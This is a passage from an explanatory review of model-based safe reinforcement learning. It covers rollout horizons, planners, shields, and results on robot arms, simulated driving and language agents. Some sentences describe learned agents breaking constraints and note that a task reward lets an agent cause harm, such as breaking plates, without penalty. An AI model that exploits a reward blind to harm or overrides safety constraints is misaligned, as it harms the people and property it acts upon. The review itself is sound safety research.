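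Delgrange and colleagues built a maze that shows how this happens during learning. The agent enters one of two corridors, the second only rarely, and earns a reward of 1 for each move right. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns another 1. Moving up there earns a large reward in the first corridor but brings a much larger penalty in the second.

While the policy always moves right, the two end cells have the same value, so an encoder can merge them without making value predictions worse. Ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization did merge them. Moving up then looked bad on average, and the agent reached a return of only about 4.8. DeepSPI kept the cells separate, learned to move up only in the first corridor, and reached about 8.

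A distinction can therefore be irrelevant under the current policy but essential under the next, which is another reason to change the policy slowly. In the maze, the penalty was part of the reward. If harm is instead a separate cost, a state representation can distinguish every reward value and still merge a safe situation with a dangerous one.

### When the danger lies beyond the trusted horizon

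How far ahead an agent must look to avoid a danger depends on the environment, and its model may not have enough data to predict that far reliably. MACURA stops its rollouts after 10 steps at most, and the best schedule for the hopper ended at 15. Both are too short for the braking car and the crossroads task. Wang and colleagues warn that a rollout can be useful for learning and still be too short to show that a long-term safety condition holds.

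An agent can shorten the horizon it needs for some dangers by acting more cautiously. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops from 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) in one second, or 10 steps of 0.1 seconds. If its model is reliable for only 10 steps, the car can check a full stop from speeds up to 29 km/h, but not from 72 km/h. The trusted horizon therefore limits how fast the car can safely go, and this limit rises as the model improves. Slowing down does not help in the crossroads task, where the first choice commits the agent to one road for 100 steps.

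The designer has to decide how to treat the part of the future that the model can't predict reliably. If a rollout stops where the model becomes unreliable, the predicted cost beyond that point is zero unless the critic adds an estimate, so the unknown part is treated as safe. A penalty or a fixed threshold treats it as partly or wholly dangerous, but the robot may then stand still. *Rethinking World Models* suggests that the agent look again or wait before any irreversible action while a critical uncertainty remains. This requires waiting to be safe, which is true for a parked robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

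The conflict between stopping a rollout early and looking far enough ahead is usually worst near a hazard. Recordings are often scarcest there, so the networks' predictions are likely to disagree, and a rule like MACURA's would end those rollouts early. The policy would then train mostly on rollouts from the middle of the yard, where looking ahead matters least.

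## Should the predictions be used in training, while acting, or both?

Most of the methods so far use predictions to train a policy, which then acts without running rollouts. An agent can also run its model before every action, starting from its current observation. Some agents use these rollouts to search for a plan. Others use them as a *shield*, which checks the action a trained policy proposes and replaces it if the predictions show danger.

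Suppose someone leaves a pallet in the delivery robot's corridor. A trained policy responds well only if its training covered something similar. A planner can find a route around the pallet that it has never practised, as long as its model correctly predicts what happens near a pallet. If a person walks across the corridor, the planner forecasts again from each new camera image, so earlier errors don't build up.

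Planning while acting takes time. A robot that acts ten times a second has a tenth of a second for all its rollouts, whereas a trained policy needs only one pass through its networks. A plan also covers only a few steps, while a policy trained with a critic can learn from consequences far beyond any single rollout. Sikchi and colleagues partly made up for this by adding the critic's value at the end of each plan.

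### Searching for a safe plan

Huang and colleagues built two planning variants of SafeDreamer, OSRP and OSRP-Lag. Before each action, OSRP goes through these steps:

1. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a Gaussian distribution.
2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
3. The program scales the predicted cost up to the length of a whole episode and compares it with the limit.
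4. If enough sequences meet the limit, the program keeps those with the highest reward among them. Otherwise it keeps the sequences with the lowest cost.
5. It moves the Gaussian to the average and spread of the sequences it kept, and starts again from step 1.

After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final distribution, then plans again. Each decision therefore takes 45,000 predicted steps. The program can run the 500 sequences in parallel, but it must compute 90 steps one after another.

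The scaling makes the limit strict. With a limit of 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the predicted cost over 15 steps must stay below 0.03, so a single predicted collision rules a sequence out. But a collision at step 16 doesn't count. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may fail when it needs to detect a hazard beyond its horizon. OSRP-Lag therefore ranks the permitted sequences by reward minus a weighted long-term cost, which includes the cost critic's estimate. Its Lagrange multiplier depends on the real cost of each episode, not the predicted cost. In the harder goal task, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP.

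Accurate prediction alone doesn't solve the problem of short plans. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model, with the same horizon but only 150 sequences and no critics. It struggled to stay safe in the button task, where obstacles move, which they attribute to the missing cost critic.

### Planner against trained actor

In the button task with camera images, OSRP earned more reward than SafeDreamer's trained actor. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning let OSRP predict the obstacles' movements in real time. But the two variants also treat cost differently. The actor learns from a cost critic that estimates costs beyond the rollout, while OSRP leaves out any costs after 15 steps, which may let it choose actions with higher reward.

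In the pushing task, the best strategy is for the robot to wedge its front into a gap in the box and push quickly. The trained actor learned this, but both planners struggled to find it. Huang and colleagues blame the limited number and length of the sampled sequences. The planner's settings may be another reason. With sensor readings as input, the planner adds some sequences proposed by an actor trained for reward, but with images it adds none, so it had to find a precise series of movements by random search at every step.

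Latyshev and colleagues made a similar comparison with SPOWL, whose planner looks only three steps ahead but always includes sequences from the trained policy. They ran the system with planning only, with the policy only and with both. Planning worked well in the goal task, where the dynamics are simple. It also helped avoid costs in the pushing task, because the robot could predict the results of moving the box to a bad place. The policy learned faster on a four-legged robot, and planning caught up only near the end of training. In the pushing task, the combination did better than either alone, which suggests that a planner can handle pushing if a trained policy gives it good sequences to start from.

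SPOWL combines a learned policy with a planner and compares their actions before each step. It averages the predicted reward and cost of the policy's rollouts, then searches for action sequences that are at least as good on both. The robot takes the planned action only if the critics also estimate that it is no worse than the policy's action on reward and on cost. Otherwise it follows the policy. More than 60% of the robot's actions came from the planner.

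This moving standard replaces a fixed limit, which Latyshev and colleagues found hard to set. A limit of 1 on the cost of a three-step plan could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Much lower limits kept the robot safe but reduced its reward. Adding the critic's long-term estimate meant that the agent explored little early in training, when the policy was still unsafe and the estimated costs were so high that few plans met the limit.

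But SPOWL only compares a plan's predicted cost with the policy's, so a plan with a cost of 7 passes if the policy's cost is 8. This may help explain why SPOWL was unsafe early in training.

After 5 million steps on the four-legged robot's goal task, SPOWL reached a reward of 19.0 with a safety cost of 0.3. TD-MPC2, which ignores safety, reached a reward of 27.9 with a cost of 72.6, while SafeDreamer's reward was only 1.1. In the button task, the model-free method CVPO matched SPOWL's reward of about 10, but its cost was ten times as high. However, model-free methods often need more than 5 million steps.

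### Estimating the chance of harm

A shield checks the actions proposed by a policy trained to seek reward. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) add a shield to DreamerV3. They train a task policy for reward and a backup policy that only minimises cost. Before each action, the shield rolls the task policy forward 512 times and counts how many rollouts stay safe. If at least 99% do, the agent takes the proposed action. If six or more are unsafe, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

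The rollouts run for 15 steps, but the shield tries to look 30 steps ahead by adding a *safety critic*, which estimates the cost that would follow if the task policy continued. A rollout $\tau$ counts as safe if

$$\text{cost}(\tau) < \gamma^{T-1} C$$

where $C$ is the cost of one violation and $T$ is the look-ahead of 30 steps. A violation at step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t-1}C$, so any violation within 30 steps takes the total to the threshold or above it.

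However, the critic's estimate is an average over possible futures. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about $0.75\,C$. If half the futures after step 15 contain a violation, the estimate is at most $0.5\,C$, and the rollout still counts as safe. The critic therefore helps the shield detect mainly those later harms that are very likely, and the shield can miss a serious but uncertain danger until it is within 15 steps.

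Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games with rules such as not crashing the car or not running out of oxygen. They compared it with plain DreamerV3 and a version with a Lagrangian penalty. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

| Game | Violations: plain | Violations: Lagrangian | Violations: shield | Best score: plain | Best score: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
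| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with plain DreamerV3, with little or no loss in the best score. Safety and reward probably go together in these games, since an agent that avoids being hit can play for longer. Each result comes from a single run. In Enduro, the model-free agent Rainbow had only 108,000 violations without a shield. The shielded agents still committed thousands of violations, partly because the model, the critic and the backup policy all start untrained.

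### When two policies fight for control

*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test. It also has two actors, one trained for reward and one for safety. Before each action, it rolls the reward-seeking actor forward once and adds up the predicted costs. If the sum exceeds a budget, the safe actor takes over for that step.

The safe actor minimises predicted cost, but it also learns to imitate the reward-seeking actor. For this it uses a discriminator, a network that tries to tell which of the two actors chose an action. This should keep the robot working on its task after a switch. (As printed, the update lowers the Lagrange multiplier when cost is too high, which is presumably a sign error.)

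Oseni and colleagues tested Nightmare Dreamer on a task in which a robot earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a boundary. With a point robot and with a car, Nightmare Dreamer reached high reward at almost no cost after 1 million training steps, while the model-free baselines trained for 10 million. The researchers did not compare it with SafeDreamer or any other system with a world model, so the results don't show whether switching between two actors is better than training a single safe one.

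Switching can also leave a robot stuck. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, applied their shield to robots in Safety Gym and found that returns varied widely. They suspect the two policies were competing. If the shortest route crosses a hazard, the task policy drives towards it, the shield brakes, and the task policy tries the same route again. They therefore added safety information to the task policy's training. The simplest version uses a critic that penalises danger. Training became more stable and the system had far fewer violations than other safety-aware methods, so an agent with a shield still benefits from learning about danger in training.

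### Does a way out remain?

These two systems predict what would happen if the reward-seeking policy continued, but not whether the backup could still prevent the harm. In the braking example, where the car needs 25 metres to stop, a shield that predicts 10 steps ahead at constant speed reacts too late. With 30 steps, the backup takes over at 60 metres, long before it has to.

A different test is whether the car could still stop if it took the proposed action and then braked. The car covers 2 metres in one more step at constant speed, so this test fails at 27 metres, just before braking becomes unavoidable. The test needs a prediction of the full stop and a backup that can stop the car. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) address this problem for robots with cameras by using a world model to learn the internal states from which failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, can no longer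 be avoided.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* by Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), the engineer supplies a reliable model of what is safe and a fallback controller. The agent's own model only helps it choose among the safe actions, so errors in that model can lead to a longer route but not to a collision. The shield checks whether the trained policy stays safe for the next $N$ steps. If it doesn't, the program copies the policy's value estimates for nearby positions, improves them by simulated practice with the shield on, and picks a new action.

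Jin and colleagues trained an agent in small grid worlds, then changed the layout. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route, and in the other, a gate stayed closed until the third step. Without a shield or retraining, the agent hit the obstacle in both tests. The table gives the number of steps relative to the shortest possible route, and the computing time per step.

| Agent | Blocked route: length | Blocked route: time | Gate: length | Gate: time |
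|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained in the new layout, no shield | 1.00 | 0.72 s | 1.35 | 0.73 s |
| Shield that only stops the agent | never arrives | – | 1.00 | 0.75 s |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | never arrives | – | 1.07 | 0.86 s |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 | 1.15 s | 1.06 | 0.94 s |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 | 1.76 s | 1.05 | 0.97 s |

Looking one step further ahead was enough for the agent to find a way round the new obstacles without retraining. It adapted so quickly because its safety model already included those obstacles, which a learned model would first have to detect. The shield that only stops the agent did best at the gate because the gate happened to open soon.

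Moving obstacles are harder to shield against. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the area of these grids. A shield with a strict guarantee would have to keep the agent out of all 25 cells.

### What can a shield guarantee when its model is learned?

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) guarantee that the shield's estimate of the chance of harm within $n$ steps has an error of at most $\epsilon$ if the learned transition probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon/n$ in every state. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.09 and the look-ahead to 30 steps, so the difference can be at most 0.3%. They don't show that DreamerV3 is that accurate, and it is least likely to be accurate near hazards that the agent has rarely seen.

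The number of rollouts $m$ must also satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

for the estimate to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With 512 rollouts, this gives a confidence of only about 75% for each check. Reaching 95% would take 911 rollouts. More rollouts reduce only the random error, not the model's own.

Even a correct estimate covers only the next few steps and assumes that the agent follows the task policy. Once the shield intervenes, safety depends on the backup policy, which also has to learn its task. The shield is meant to keep the chance of harm in any 30 steps at or below 10%, but an agent that took a 10% risk in each of ten such periods would have about a 65% chance of harm over 300 steps ($1-0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$).

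Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield cannot always enforce a limit on total risk without blocking some safe policies, even when the model is perfect. Suppose chance sends the robot to one of two yards with equal probability, each yard has a shortcut that always ends in a fall, and the limit on falls is 50%. A policy can take the shortcut in one yard and stay within the limit, but not in both. When the robot reaches the first yard, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second, so it must either block some safe policies or allow an unsafe one. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep the total risk within the limit but sometimes block safe behaviour. These shields become less restrictive as they process more examples of past behaviour, though they may need very many.

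All of these guarantees hold only within the assumed model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by learning a range for each transition probability and requiring safety for the worst values in these ranges. With high confidence, the true values lie within the ranges, and if they do, the guarantee also holds in the real environment. In its experiments, the agents' returns recovered as more data narrowed the ranges. The method learns separate transition probabilities for a Markov decision process, which is very different from training a network to predict camera images.

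### Training with the shield in the model

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions both in training and while acting. Its system, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, such as one trained in a simulator. A critic estimates the cost of taking a proposed action and then following the cautious policy, adding extra cost wherever the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode, and if the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

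Suppose the cost limit is 2 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, an action with an estimated cost of 1.2 is allowed because the total would be 1.7. An action with an estimated cost of 1.8 would bring the total to 2.3, so the cautious policy acts instead. Keeping a running total prevents small risks from adding up unnoticed. The check needs no rollouts while the robot acts because the critic has already learned from them.

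The new policy trains in the world model under the same rule. An imagined rollout ends where the cautious policy would take over, and its last reward is a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. So the new policy learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more without one, which should reduce the conflict that Goodall and Belardinelli suspected.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's policy meets the cost limit with high probability. The proof requires a cautious policy that is safe and a model whose error bands contain the true dynamics. The practical version replaces those error bands with the disagreement among an ensemble of networks, which can miss a danger that no network predicts. Like any limit on expected cost, the guarantee also allows rare accidents.

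In five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning. None of the three other methods did so in every task. The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres, with about 17 milliseconds for each decision. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while staying within the limit.

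## What has been shown on robots, in driving and with language agents?

SOOPER's remote-controlled car had to keep its real-world safety penalties within a limit. Other tests on physical robots used different measures. Yin and colleagues counted completed tasks and human takeovers on their robot hand, and Li, Krause and Hutter scored their walking robots mainly on how well they followed speed commands. Researchers have since used predicted futures to train robot arms, driving agents and language agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step). Most of the results are good, but only the studies that measured harm provide evidence about safety.

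### A robot arm trained inside a video model

*SafeDojo* trains vision-language-action policies, which are large networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output the movements of a robot arm. Its world model is a version of the video generator Wan 2.2 that also takes the arm's movements as input. The policy outputs eight movements, the world model generates the next eight frames, and the policy continues from there. A rollout can run for 240 steps, or 512 for tasks with two parts.

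Two smaller networks evaluate each rollout. One scores every predicted frame for success. The other predicts the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle in each of the eight steps. It uses only the proposed movements and the model's internal state before the chunk, so errors in the current chunk's predicted frames can't affect its estimate, though errors in earlier chunks can. In a test on a single task, adding the chunk's predicted states raised the share of safe successes only from 48% to 50% and lowered overall success from 60% to 58%.

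The cost $c_i$ of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a long harmless stretch doesn't hide a brief collision. The program compares 16 rollouts with the same starting image and instruction and gives each one the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{sd}(c)}$$

where $r_i$ is its average success score and $\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Take a rollout whose reward is one standard deviation above the group's average and whose cost is two above. With $\eta = 0.2$ its advantage is 0.6, and training makes its actions more likely. With $\eta = 0.6$ the advantage is −0.2.

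The multiplier, which sets the weight of safety, is supposed to adjust automatically during training, but training lasts for only 20 to 100 updates and each one changes it very little. The results therefore depend heavily on its starting value, which in practice the designer still has to tune by hand. On the task used for these tests, the policy completed the job without a collision in 38% of episodes with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

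The main simulated tests used 16 tasks with an obstacle close to the target object (Level I) or farther away along the arm's path (Level II). All policies trained only on Level I. Collision rates in the table are averages over the 16 tasks. A safe success is a task completed without a collision.

| Method | Level I: collisions | Level I: safe success | Level II: collisions | Level II: safe success |
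|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 36.1% | 39.0% | 29.4% | 43.4% |
| Geometric filter on each action (AEGIS) | 18.5% | 28.5% | 11.5% | 30.5% |
| Model-free learning with a cost limit (SafeVLA) | 28.8% | 45.0% | 24.1% | 49.5% |
| Learning in a video model without a cost (WMPO) | 35.6% | 44.9% | 31.8% | 46.1% |
| SafeDojo | 27.3% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo collided less often at both levels than WMPO, which also learns in a video model, so its cost signal reduced collisions. But it collided about as often as SafeVLA. Its lead over SafeVLA at Level I came almost entirely from finishing more tasks. At Level II, the two tied on safe success, and SafeVLA had slightly fewer collisions. AEGIS had the fewest collisions but completed only about a third of the tasks.

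SafeDojo's clearer advantage over SafeVLA is that it needs fewer unsafe episodes to learn. For one group of four tasks, SafeVLA went through 4,282 unsafe episodes in the simulator. SafeDojo learned from 750 recorded ones and needed no more during policy training. On a real arm, that difference would determine whether the method could be used.

The researchers then tested the policies on real Franka arms with a box in the way, running ten trials on each of five tasks. They added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task for these tests, and all the collision data came from simulation. ReSim also used simulation to supply missing hazard data for driving.

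| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 20/50 | 18/50 |
| WoVR (video model, no cost) | 33/50 | 11/50 |
| SafeDojo | 38/50 | 35/50 |

WoVR touched the box in two thirds of its successful trials, and SafeDojo in 3 of 38. This is good evidence that a cost learned from imagined and simulated contact can carry over to a real arm. The evidence is limited because the results don't show how often the arm hit the box in failed trials, and because WoVR used one policy for a group of tasks while SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task.

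Meeting the limit inside the model also did not prevent collisions in the simulator. On the tuning task, the final policy's predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, but it still hit the obstacle in 28% of simulator episodes. The limit applies to an average of contact probabilities, not to the share of episodes with a collision, which matters more in practice.

### Learning to avoid new obstacles on the robot itself

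SafeDojo stops learning before it reaches the real arm, but *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) continues learning on the robot. The system, which builds on SafeDreamer, first trains a world model and a policy on recordings, using 15-step rollouts. It then fine-tunes both while the robot works.

SafeDreamer's actor weighs cost with the same multiplier everywhere. FOSP adds a weight that depends on the state. A separate network estimates $u(s)$, the probability that the policy will at some point violate a constraint if it continues from state $s$. Leaving out a Lagrangian penalty and a term that keeps the policy close to the recordings, the policy maximises

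$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-u(s))\,A_r(s,a) - u(s)\,A_c(s,a)\big]$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost. For an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3, the total is 1.5 when $u$ is 0.1 and −0.5 when $u$ is 0.5. The same shortcut is therefore acceptable in the open and unacceptable close to an obstacle.

Fine-tuning keeps the old policy frozen and trains a new one beside it. At each step both propose an action, and the program picks one at random, favouring the action with more predicted reward and less predicted cost. The listed temperature for this draw is 10. Taken literally, that gives each action a chance between 45% and 55%, because the scores being compared differ by 2 at most. The number is probably meant as an inverse temperature, which would make the draw strongly favour the higher-scoring action.

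Cao and colleagues tested a real Franka arm on reaching a target while avoiding blocks on a table. They first steered the arm through 200 recorded runs, and it touched a block in 50 of them. They labelled contacts and successes by hand. Then they changed the shape of the blocks or target, or the number of blocks, and ran 20 tests per task.

| New task | Collisions in 20 tests (before → during → after fine-tuning) | Successes in 20 tests (before → during → after fine-tuning) |
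|---|---|---|
| First | 10 → 8 → 4 | 8 → 9 → 13 |
| Second | 10 → 9 → 6 | 6 → 7 → 12 |
| Third | 12 → 8 → 4 | 4 → 8 → 10 |

Over the three tasks, collisions fell from 32 in 60 tests to 14 in 60 after only 40 update steps, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. But the robot hit something in about 40% of tests while it was learning, which contradicts the claim in an appendix that FOSP can learn with zero constraint violations. The comparison with SafeDreamer on the real arm has only pictures of individual runs, without rates, so the experiment doesn't show how much FOSP's additions contributed.

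In simulated tests by the same group, the final policy became aggressive and often broke the constraints when most of the recordings were safe, and became too cautious to explore when most were unsafe. Cao and colleagues blame the world model, which can't predict costs accurately from unbalanced data.

### Crossing an intersection among recorded cars

No carmaker would accept that kind of learning on a road, so driving studies use simulators, many of which replay real traffic. In *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of intersections without traffic lights and replaced one car at a time with their agent. The agent follows the replaced car's route and chooses only a target speed of 0, 3, 6 or 9 metres per second.

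The world model PIWM resembles DreamerV3 but differs in two ways. It keeps a separate state for each of up to ten nearby vehicles and learns how they influence one another, while DreamerV3 compresses the whole scene into one state. It also learns to predict where the agent's car and the five nearest vehicles will be over the next two seconds, rather than to reconstruct what it has just observed, as DreamerV3 does. A car about to turn and one about to stop can look the same now, so a state trained only to reconstruct the present may not distinguish them.

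The policy then trains on 15-step rollouts in this model, as in DreamerV3. At ten steps per second, each rollout covers 1.5 seconds. Collisions reduce the reward, more so at higher speed, and there is no separate cost signal.

Gao and colleagues trained on 476 recorded situations and tested on 156 others, with three training runs per method.

| Method | Success | Collision | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
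| Random speeds | 41.7% | 46.8% | 11.5% |
| Soft Actor-Critic (model-free) | 45.9% | 38.5% | 15.6% |
| DreamerV3 | 56.0% | 32.1% | 12.0% |
| PIWM | 74.8% | 23.9% | 1.3% |

More than half of PIWM's advantage over DreamerV3 in success rate came from fewer time-outs, and the rest came from fewer collisions. Choosing speeds at random succeeded in 42% of the situations, so many were easy. A version of PIWM with separate vehicle states but no trajectory prediction succeeded in 61.1%, so learning to predict the other cars' paths accounts for most of the improvement.

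How far ahead those paths reached also mattered. Success was highest when the model learned to predict 2 to 3 seconds. With 1 to 1.5 seconds the state contained too little about the other drivers' intentions, and with 3.5 to 4 seconds the predictions had drifted so far from the truth that success fell again. (This is the span of the prediction task that shapes the state. The rollouts themselves stayed at 15 steps.)

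A collision in nearly one situation in four would be intolerable on a road, but the test is also unfair to the agent. The other cars follow their recorded movements whatever the agent does, so they can hit it where a real driver would have braked. The model therefore has no examples of drivers reacting to the agent, and a policy trained in it can't learn that edging forward may persuade another driver to yield.

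### Does a more accurate forecast prevent more collisions?

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) comes closest to answering this, because it keeps the decision-maker fixed and changes only the forecast. The car in the study takes instructions from a passenger, such as "I'm late for a meeting". Jev, a commercial model released to a limited group in September 2026, makes the decisions. It returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers, rather than text, in about 0.13 seconds.

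Every half second, the car can keep its lane and speed, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. For each option, a small language model reads the last few positions of the nearby vehicles as text and predicts how up to nine vehicles will accelerate and steer over the next two seconds. Ordinary code turns these predictions into paths and works out whether the car would collide, how close it would come to other vehicles, and where it would end up. Jev receives the results in words and is told to avoid any option marked as a collision or a danger if a safe one exists. The predictions don't train Jev, so this is planning while acting, not policy learning.

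The researchers forced wrong manoeuvres in about half of the simulated training episodes so that the world model had examples of danger to learn from. On a roundabout, the model missed 7.5% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 1.1% of the safe ones. A forecast that assumes all other cars keep their current speed and heading missed 29% and raised false alarms for 13%.

Having a forecast made an enormous difference. When Jev had only a description of the scene, the car collided in 26.0% of simulated merges and in 48.2% of episodes in replayed motorway traffic. With either forecast, both rates fell below 3%. The choice between the two forecasts hardly mattered for collisions:

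| Test and forecast | Collisions | Slowing down looked dangerous after a request to stop | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, constant velocity | 2.8% | 36% of decisions | stopped in 90 of 100 cases |
| Merge, world model | 2.4% | 9% | stopped in 100 of 100 cases |
| Roundabout, constant velocity | 0% | 87% | stopped after 8.3 s |
| Roundabout, world model | 0% | 0% | stopped after 2.2 s |
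| Replayed traffic, constant velocity | 1.8% | 69% | stopped after 3.4 s |
| Replayed traffic, world model | 2.8% | 37% | stopped after 1.8 s |

In replayed traffic, the learned world model did slightly worse than the constant-velocity forecast, though the difference could easily be chance. The car collided only with the world model in 10 episodes and only with the constant-velocity forecast in 5. The constant-velocity forecast also detected more of the actions that would have ended in a collision, 95% against 91%.

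The better model improved how well the car obeyed its passenger. The constant-velocity model assumes that the car behind will not brake, so it predicts a rear-end collision if the car slows down, and the car keeps going when the passenger has asked it to stop. A false alarm like this wastes time but causes no accident as long as another safe option remains. A missed danger causes an accident only if the agent would have picked the dangerous action.

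Even a perfect two-second forecast can come too late to prevent a collision. In the merging test, eight of the 12 collisions that happened when the world model was in use involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp, where every option had looked dangerous for several steps. These cars were probably in an irrecoverable state when the warning came. The cars reached 25 metres per second when the passenger was in a hurry, and a car at that speed needs more than three seconds to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared.

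The test conditions were favourable. The system received exact positions instead of camera images, and Qu and colleagues did not test it on a real vehicle. In the replayed traffic, other drivers braked for the car when it was directly ahead and too close, but they stayed in their recorded lanes. The model gives no estimate of its own uncertainty, so it can't signal that a scene is unlike anything in its training data.

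### Language agents that value predicted consequences

A language agent's environment is often text as well. An agent in the game ALFWorld might have to type commands to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet, and it receives a reward of 1 if it finishes within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. If it puts the plate away dirty, the 0 at the end doesn't show which command was the mistake.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WM-PPO, which adds a world model to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). At each step, the policy suggests four commands and carries out the first. The world model, a language model trained on the agent's own experience, predicts the game's response to each distinct command, and the critic estimates the probability of success after each predicted response. The method predicts only one step ahead and relies on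 the critic to account for everything later.

The command with the highest estimate becomes the preferred one. Each of the four suggestions then gets an extra advantage

$$A_k^{\text{aux}} = w\,(z_k - \bar z)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if suggestion $k$ is the preferred command and 0 if not, and $\bar z$ is the average over the four. If all four differ, the preferred one gets $+0.75w$ and the others $-0.25w$ each. The policy thus learns from commands it never carried out. The average of the four estimates also serves as an additional target for the critic.

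The weight $w$ guards against bad advice. In a preliminary test, the critic ordered only 57% of pairs of commands correctly, but it was right about 11 of the 12 pairs in which one command always led to success and the other never did. WM-PPO therefore trusts a comparison according to how well earlier comparisons with a similar gap between the estimates turned out:

$$w = \min\!\left(1,\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05}\right)\right)$$

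Here $n$ is the number of such comparisons, and $g$ is how much the preferred command improved the real success rate. With 100 comparisons and an improvement of 4 percentage points, $w$ is 0.57. With fewer than 20 comparisons, $w$ is zero.

To measure $g$, the program replays a game up to some step, tries a different command and plays on to the end. This is harmless in a text game, but if an agent has access to someone's email or bank account, testing whether a warning was right would mean taking the action it warned against.

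The success rate rose from 63.5% with plain PPO to 87.5% on ALFWorld, and from 39.3% to 52.9% on ScienceWorld, a harder game about school science experiments. The best other improved version of PPO did as well on ALFWorld but scored 6.5 points lower on ScienceWorld. The trained policy acts without the world model.

These results measure task success, and the training objective has no term for harm. An agent that broke three plates while cleaning a fourth would still earn the full reward. The critic penalises actions that make the goal unreachable, some of which are also unsafe, but it doesn't penalise harm that leaves the goal reachable. A second critic that predicts harm would be the obvious addition.

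Such a critic would depend on the world model's least accurate predictions, those about things the agent has not yet seen. In a preliminary version, the model's predictions exactly matched 99.7% of replies that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. These errors did limited damage to task success, since choosing commands by their predicted consequences gave about 70% of the gain from choosing them by their true consequences. The errors matter more when an unseen object may be dangerous.

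### Agents that write down their own forecasts

In *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model with about 2 billion parameters makes its own forecasts instead of using a separate world model. Before each action, it writes a short summary of how it expects the task to unfold, a few keywords, and its confidence that the plan will succeed. The forecast covers the rest of the task rather than a fixed number of steps.

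Teaching a finished model to write in this format produced forecasts that looked plausible but were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore started earlier, inserting summaries of what happened next into a large collection of recorded agent runs and training on those first. They then taught the model the format, and finally used reinforcement learning with a reward for keywords that turned up later in the run and a reward for honest confidence:

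$$R_{\text{calib}} = I - (q - I)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence and $I$ is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An agent that fails gets −0.81 if it claimed 90% and −0.25 if it claimed 50%. The average reward is highest when the agent states its true probability of being right. The stated confidence also enters the policy's advantage, so training favours actions that follow a confident forecast. The calibration reward therefore has to keep the agent from simply claiming to be sure.

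The agent averaged 50.6 on seven sets of questions that it answered with the help of a search engine. A version that predicted future states but no confidence averaged 48.7, and one that wrote the full forecast but trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 49.1. On competition mathematics, the agent averaged 29.5% correct answers, compared with 27.7% for the version without confidence. These gains are small, and again they concern only task success. The agent's confidence describes how likely an answer is to be right, but not what happens if it is wrong.

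Predictive guards such as JANUS address harm more directly, by forecasting whether an agent's next action would cause it. They do not change the agent's policy, so they can protect an agent that nobody can retrain. However, the agent learns nothing from the guard and may propose the same harmful action again, as Goodall and Belardinelli suspected of their shielded robots.

### How much real harm did anyone count?

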